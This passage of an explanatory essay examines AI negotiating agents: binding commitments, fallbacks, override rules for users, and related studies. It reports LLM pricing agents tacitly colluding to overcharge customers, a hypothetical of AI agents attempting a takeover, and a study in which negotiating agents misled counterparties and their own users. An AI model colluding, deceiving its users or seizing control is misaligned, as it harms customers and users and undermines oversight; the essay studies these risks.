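A related problem resembles the way insurance can make people careless. Suppose the buyer demands 60% of the surplus whether or not the seller takes part in the improvement, but would have demanded only 50% if he had known she would refuse. He doesn't penalise her for taking part, but he demands more because he hopes she will. The Center has not decided whether an agent must also rule this out.

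Even a successful fallback may be unpleasant. In one of the Center's examples, two AI agents disagree over the values of a powerful successor, and one has threatened to set off a doomsday device. Under their fallback, both attempt a takeover without using the device. They still have no agreement, but the conflict is less destructive.

### Sellers who bind themselves to each other

Breakdown is one harm to avoid, but agents that cooperate too well can also hurt people outside the deal, most obviously when competing sellers keep prices high. *Observable Contracts* uses a market with two competing firms as its worked example. In such a market, an outcome that is efficient for the firms can amount to a cartel that overcharges their customers.

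Some AI agents already price above the competitive level without any means of binding themselves. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms each used a language model to set prices. In every period, each agent saw both firms' prices and the demand for its own product. The agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit, and the instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation or who the competitor was. Although the agents could not send messages, they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

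Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the firms close to monopoly profit. The researchers then reset some simulations and replaced an agent's reasoning with text that advised avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of why prices were high. An August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

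It is less clear how robust such collusion would be in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model to predict that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, and tests this with agents running on DeepSeek-R1. Fish and colleagues found that their results held when the pricing agents differed from each other and when the agents were told to care less about the future. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that with an older kind of learning algorithm, the stability of high prices depended on timing and on what the algorithms could observe.

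A small calculation shows why patience matters and what binding commitments would change. Suppose two dealers can each supply the same bicycle for $300, and every customer will pay up to $400. Competition pushes the price towards $300. If both dealers ask $400 and share the customers equally, each earns $50 per customer on average. A dealer who asks $399 takes the next customer and earns $99, but starts a price war and earns nothing afterwards. If each future sale counts for a fraction δ of the one before, staying at $400 is worth

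50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

This exceeds $99 only if δ is at least about 0.49. A dealer with a δ of 0.3 values the arrangement at about $71, so it undercuts and the high price doesn't last. But suppose each dealer's program verifiably asks $400 if and only if the other's does. Undercutting then fails at once, even for a dealer who cares only about today's sale. Verifiable commitments would therefore let even impatient dealers keep the price high, and customers would lose up to $100 each.

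Such programs could also help regulators. When separate agents arrive at high prices, they leave little evidence of an agreement, whereas code that makes one dealer's price depend on the other's is a written agreement. Sellers could hide that code inside a confidential mediator, so a competition authority would want the power to inspect the code the mediator runs. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so firms may not escape blame by pointing to the software.

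A marketplace could enforce promises between a buyer and a seller but refuse to enforce any commitment that links one seller's prices to another's. Sellers could still make price-linking commitments elsewhere, but the marketplace could deny them the use of its escrow and records for that purpose.

### Who commits first, and how fast others find out

If only one side can commit to a demand, the two sides cannot lock in incompatible demands. Shops do this every day when they set fixed prices that customers can take or leave. The risk is an unequal split. If only the buyer's agent could commit, it might demand a price of $301, and the seller would still do slightly better to accept. Incompatible commitments become likely when both sides have the same tools for committing and each thinks it can act first.

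Faster verification helps if the commitments come at different times. Suppose each agent commits to a demand at a random moment during one hour, but gives way if it learns of the other's demand before committing. If verification takes a fraction *d* of the hour, the chance that both commit unaware of each other's demand is 2d − d². That is 19% when verification takes six minutes and about 0.06% when it takes one second. But if both agents commit the instant the talks open, even one-second verification is too slow to warn either of them.

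A marketplace could prevent this by recording commitments one at a time and rejecting any that conflict with an earlier one, but the agent with the fastest connection might then take nearly the whole surplus. Binding the parties only to terms both have accepted would be safer. AP2's closed mandates largely work like this, because the buyer's side signs them for a checkout the seller has already signed. The buyer could use an open mandate as a threat by showing the seller a $340 cap, but he can sign a new mandate with a higher cap, so the seller has reason to wait. Today's payment tools therefore seem better suited to securing deals than to locking in demands. Attested code that nobody can change would remove the safeguard of being able to revise a demand.

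Whether commitments prevent breakdown or cause it may depend most on how hard they are to verify. A fixed demand is easy to check, since "never pay more than $340" takes one line of code. The conditional commitments that DiGiovanni and colleagues need are much harder to check, because the other side has to establish how the program would respond to programs it never meets. If agents can prove only simple commitments, they will be able to prove their demands before they can prove the fallbacks that make those demands less dangerous.

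But some protective commitments are simple. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If a buyer promises not to file a complaint, the seller can see whether he has filed one without reading any code, and a $50 deposit that the buyer forfeits by filing would make the promise credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk is also asking whether a surrogate goal could replace some of the harder proofs, since a counterparty might only need to verify that the agent's goal has changed.

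Researchers could test much of this with existing models by running the same pairs of agents with no commitments, with fixed demands only, and with fixed demands plus fallbacks. They could also vary how long each agent waits to see what the other has committed to. The share of failed deals in each condition would show whether agents that can make both kinds of commitment use the protective one.

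## Whether a binding negotiator can still serve its user

A locked-in demand can make both sides lose the deal. It can also hurt the user who made it, if he gave his agent poor instructions or has since changed his mind. Yet a seller can predict a buyer's agent only to the extent that the buyer cannot redirect it, so every guarantee to the seller restricts what the buyer can later change.

### A fault disclosed in confidence

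Suppose the bicycle's gears slip and a repair costs $30, so the bicycle is worth $370 to the buyer instead of $400. The dealer, who does his own repairs, still offers $300. Splitting the $70 surplus evenly gives a price of $335. The seller won't sell to a private buyer without telling him about the fault, and a mechanic charges her $10 for a written report. She shares the report with the buyer's agent in confidence, on the understanding that it will take half the repair cost off the price and make no other use of the report. If the agent does so, the buyer gains $35 and the seller has $325 after paying the mechanic.

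Then the buyer reads the report. He realises that few private buyers want a bicycle that needs work, so the seller would probably take $305. If he can tell his agent to hold out for that, he gains $65 and she is left with $295, less than the dealer offered. A seller who expects this goes straight to the dealer, and the buyer gains nothing. So before the talks, he is better off if he cannot redirect his agent, even though he would like to once he has read the report.

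He may also have an innocent reason to step in. Suppose the report mentions the frame size, and he sees that he gave his agent the wrong one. A bicycle that doesn't fit is worth only $250 to him, so he loses $85 if his agent buys it for $335.

### Four rules for overriding an agent

The buyer's power to override his agent could follow any of four rules.

| Rule | What the buyer could lose | What the seller could lose |
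|---|---|---|
| He can override at any time | The $35 gain, because a careful seller won't confide in his agent | The $10 report and anything else she spends in reliance on the deal |
| He can override until his agent accepts | $85, if he notices the wrong frame size later | The $10 report, because he can still exploit it during the talks |
| He can cancel within a day of acceptance, for a fee | The fee | A day off the market, and any loss above the fee |
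| He can never override | $85, whenever he notices the mistake | Buyers who won't take that risk |

The second rule would protect a seller who fits a child-seat mount after the agents agree, but not one who shares a secret before the agents have agreed.

Under the third rule, the size of the fee determines whether the buyer can lower the price by threatening to cancel. If he cancels, the seller falls back on the dealer's $300, which is $35 less than the agreed price. With a $35 fee, she ends up with $335 either way, so the threat gives her no reason to lower the price. The buyer cancels only if he would lose more than $35 by keeping the bicycle, which means it is worth less than $300 to him. In that case, the dealer values it more than he does. With a $10 fee, the seller would have $310 after a cancellation, and an agent that could make the threat believable could push the price down to almost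 $310.

The right fee depends on the dealer's offer, which only the seller knows. She could claim that the dealer offered $250 and demand $85. Publishing the fee in the listing would help, because buyers could then avoid sellers who set it too high.

After receiving the report, the buyer could also keep the right to leave the talks but give up the right to change how his agent bargains. He could then avoid buying a bicycle that doesn't fit, and a $10 fee would cover the report. Leaving would help him push the seller's price down only if he could come back with a lower offer, so the marketplace would have to stop him from returning under another name.

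### What no instruction covers

Better instructions would reduce the need for overrides but not remove it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system to writing a contract. Economists have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract, one that covers every circumstance. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a contract for "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves things out, since neither party intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

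Human contracts work anyway because customs and courts fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if one appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows others would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

A negotiating agent can likewise keep a contract exactly and produce a result that neither side wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement that has the wrong terms. Suppose the bicycle contract cancels the sale if the buyer hasn't collected the bicycle by six on Saturday, and a storm closes the road that afternoon. Both people would happily wait until Sunday. But if nobody can redirect their agents, the agents cancel the sale, the seller goes to the dealer, and the parties lose the $70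 surplus.

An override that needs both users' consent would solve this problem without making either agent less reliable. The deadline protects both users, so they can waive it together. Neither can use the override to pressure the other, because a refusal leaves the original deal in force. The override wouldn't help with the wrong frame size, though, because the seller has no reason to agree.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build AI systems that can work out the unwritten terms, as the person carrying boxes does. Such an agent might extend the deadline on its own, but the seller would then have to predict its judgement as well as its rules. Its judgement is easy to predict when a road is closed, but much harder to predict on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how far a buyer may use what he has learned about slipping gears.

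Someone still has to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. According to the economic research that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, that authority should go to the party whose choices outside the contract do more to create value. By this reasoning, a seller who builds a bicycle to order needs strong protection against the buyer changing his mind, because the deal depends on work she does in advance. A shop with fifty identical bicycles in stock loses little if a buyer cancels, so the buyer can keep a broad right to override the deal.

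In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a boss can gain by staying uninformed, because her employee then trusts her not to interfere. The bicycle buyer could do something similar by having his agent withhold the report from him until the agents have settled the price. He would keep the right to redirect his agent but wouldn't know that he had anything to exploit. Once he saw the report, a right to cancel for $35 would limit his loss if the frame was the wrong size. The seller would need evidence that the agent really withholds the report, and attestation could supply it.

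### What agents learn before they bargain

The more often agents misunderstand their users, the more users need to be able to override them. In Anthropic's office market, where nobody could step in once a short interview was over, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic said it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way. Agents in its book market also knew too little about their users.

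Users may also not notice when they should step in, since users in the office market rated deals by the weaker model as fair as those by the stronger one.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent gains from talking to its user. Eight language models bargained against copies of themselves in 11,200 runs of seven games, including a bicycle sale. In some runs, each agent had a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, one agent had to learn those preferences by asking its user, played by another language model. It could consult the user privately during the talks and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

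Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. When the user answered questions at the start and afterwards only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain was 7.0%. When the user gave such replies throughout, there was no gain. Answering the agent's questions well before the talks therefore produced about half the gain, and a user can do that even if he gives up the right to override the agent later.

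However, much of the gain probably came at the other side's expense. The gain was largest in haggling over a single price and in dividing $100, where one party's gain is the other's loss. It was close to zero in the two games where both parties could do better by trading items they valued differently.

Consulting a user also made the agents less honest. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed one in 17% of runs, compared with 3% when they bargained alone. When one user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The share of runs with false, misleading or out-of-scope statements to the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer talks explained only about a third of the increase, and the misconduct didn't raise payouts.

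The agents misled their own users more often, in 14.3% of runs. One urged its user to accept an offer by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate varied widely between models; it was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A judge model identified these cases, and the users were simulated, so real users might ask harder questions. Still, a user who relies on his agent's summary may override a good deal or approve a bad one. An approval screen should therefore show the other side's actual offer, copied from the log by ordinary code.

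### Advisors, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want and what they lose by having it. They analysed the results of 243 people who played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used, in groups of three. Each group played three times, with a different kind of AI help each time, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move that the player could change. A "coach" commented on a move that the player had drafted. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On every turn, players could also ignore the AI and act alone.

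| Help available | Share of people who preferred it | Group gain, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% |
| None | 21% | 54% |

People who chose the advisor often said they liked staying in control, but the advisor raised their group's gains by less than one percentage point. The delegate did best because it proposed larger, less even trades that left both sides better off. Players with an advisor changed about 30% of its proposals, and Zhu and colleagues think these edits removed many of the best trades.

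The delegate seems to have helped other people too. In delegate games, players who made all their own proposals took 21.8% of the greatest possible group gain, compared with 17.9% for players in groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the delegate's benefit went to these players, who received better offers. If that is right, a user who insists on approving every move leaves both himself and his counterparties worse off.

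This evidence is only suggestive. Neither the group gain nor the benefit to non-users was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures for groups without AI come from the earlier study. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who didn't use it may have been better traders to begin with.

The game also left out the main reason for wanting an override, which is that an AI may misunderstand what its user wants. The researchers told each player what every chip was worth to him, and the AI worked from the same values. The experiment therefore measures what is lost through human control when the AI knows exactly what its user wants. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", a short period in which a user can stop a delegate's move, but they didn't test one.

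### A person at the point of commitment

For large deals between firms, there is a strong case for letting the agent negotiate and having a person make the commitment. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) sets out a design for this. Zhao works at Alibaba.com, a Chinese marketplace for trade between businesses.

The design separates gathering information from bargaining. The agent must fill in a set share of a checklist, 70% by default, before it can make an offer. It must then stay within its user's limits, and software checks each draft for binding language before the agent sends it. For example, the agent can write that it is "exploring" a price, but not that it agrees to one.

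In one example, a company wants to hire a developer for $80,000 to $100,000. Its agent learns 8 of 11 required facts, including the candidate's skills and start date, and proposes $90,000 to $100,000, subject to approval. The candidate asks for $105,000. The agent stops and sends the hiring manager a summary with three choices: offer $100,000, seek a bigger budget or look for someone else.

The checklist covers the agent's information about the other side. A similar checklist could cover its information about the user, so that the bicycle buyer's agent couldn't bid until the buyer had confirmed his frame size and his limit. That would catch some mistakes before anyone relied on them, so he wouldn't need an override to correct them.

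For the counterparty, this design resembles the second of the four rules. Nothing binds the company until a person approves it, so the candidate shouldn't turn down other jobs because an agent is "exploring" a salary. After approval, she can rely on the offer as much as on any other. The design has no experimental results yet. Zhao and Li acknowledge that the agent would refer more decisions to people under stricter limits.

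### When approval costs more than it saves

People delegate to save time, so approving every step "defeats much of the purpose of delegation", as Ciliberto and colleagues put it. Liang and Xu note that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that are too small to be worth a person's time. Approving 1,000 contracts at five minutes each would take a person 83 hours. If the agent referred only the unusual 5%, it would take about four hours.

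But nobody would then read the other 950 contracts. If a mistake in the firm's instructions cost $200 a contract, the firm would lose $190,000 on them. A person could approve the first 20 contracts, which takes less than two hours, and let the rest go ahead only if those looked right. That would catch a mistake that affected every contract, though probably not one that affected only a few.

Approval is worthwhile for a single deal if

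r × p × D > c,

where *p* is the chance that the agent has agreed to something its user would reject, *D* is what that deal would cost him, *r* is the chance that he spots the problem, and *c* is the cost of his time and any delay. Suppose *p* is 5% and *r* is 80%. For the bicycle, with $85 at stake, a check is worth $3.40, which easily justifies a minute of the buyer's time. For a second-hand book that could cost him $4, it is worth 16 cents.

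### Measuring how much override users need

Nobody has good figures for *p*, or for how people would use an override. Users in Pan and colleagues' study had fixed preferences, and Zhu and colleagues assigned the value of every chip, so neither experiment could show people correcting their instructions or changing their minds.

A better test would use real belongings, as Anthropic's office market did, and run separate copies of the market under each of the four rules. Users would write down what they wanted beforehand. Researchers could then compare each override with those notes and the log to tell whether the user was correcting a mistake, had changed their mind, or was trying to exploit something the other side had disclosed. They would also need to record how often sellers disclosed faults or spent money in reliance on a deal, because a broad right to override is likely to discourage both.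 The market would need to be large, because if users reversed 5% of deals, the 186 deals in Anthropic's market would have produced only about nine overrides.

If most overrides corrected mistakes that users noticed within hours, a short cancellation period with a fee would be enough. If many exploited something the other side had disclosed, agents should lose the ability to take new bargaining instructions after such a disclosure. If buyers noticed most mistakes only when the bicycle arrived, a one-day cancellation period would help few of them, and a longer interview before the talks would probably help more.
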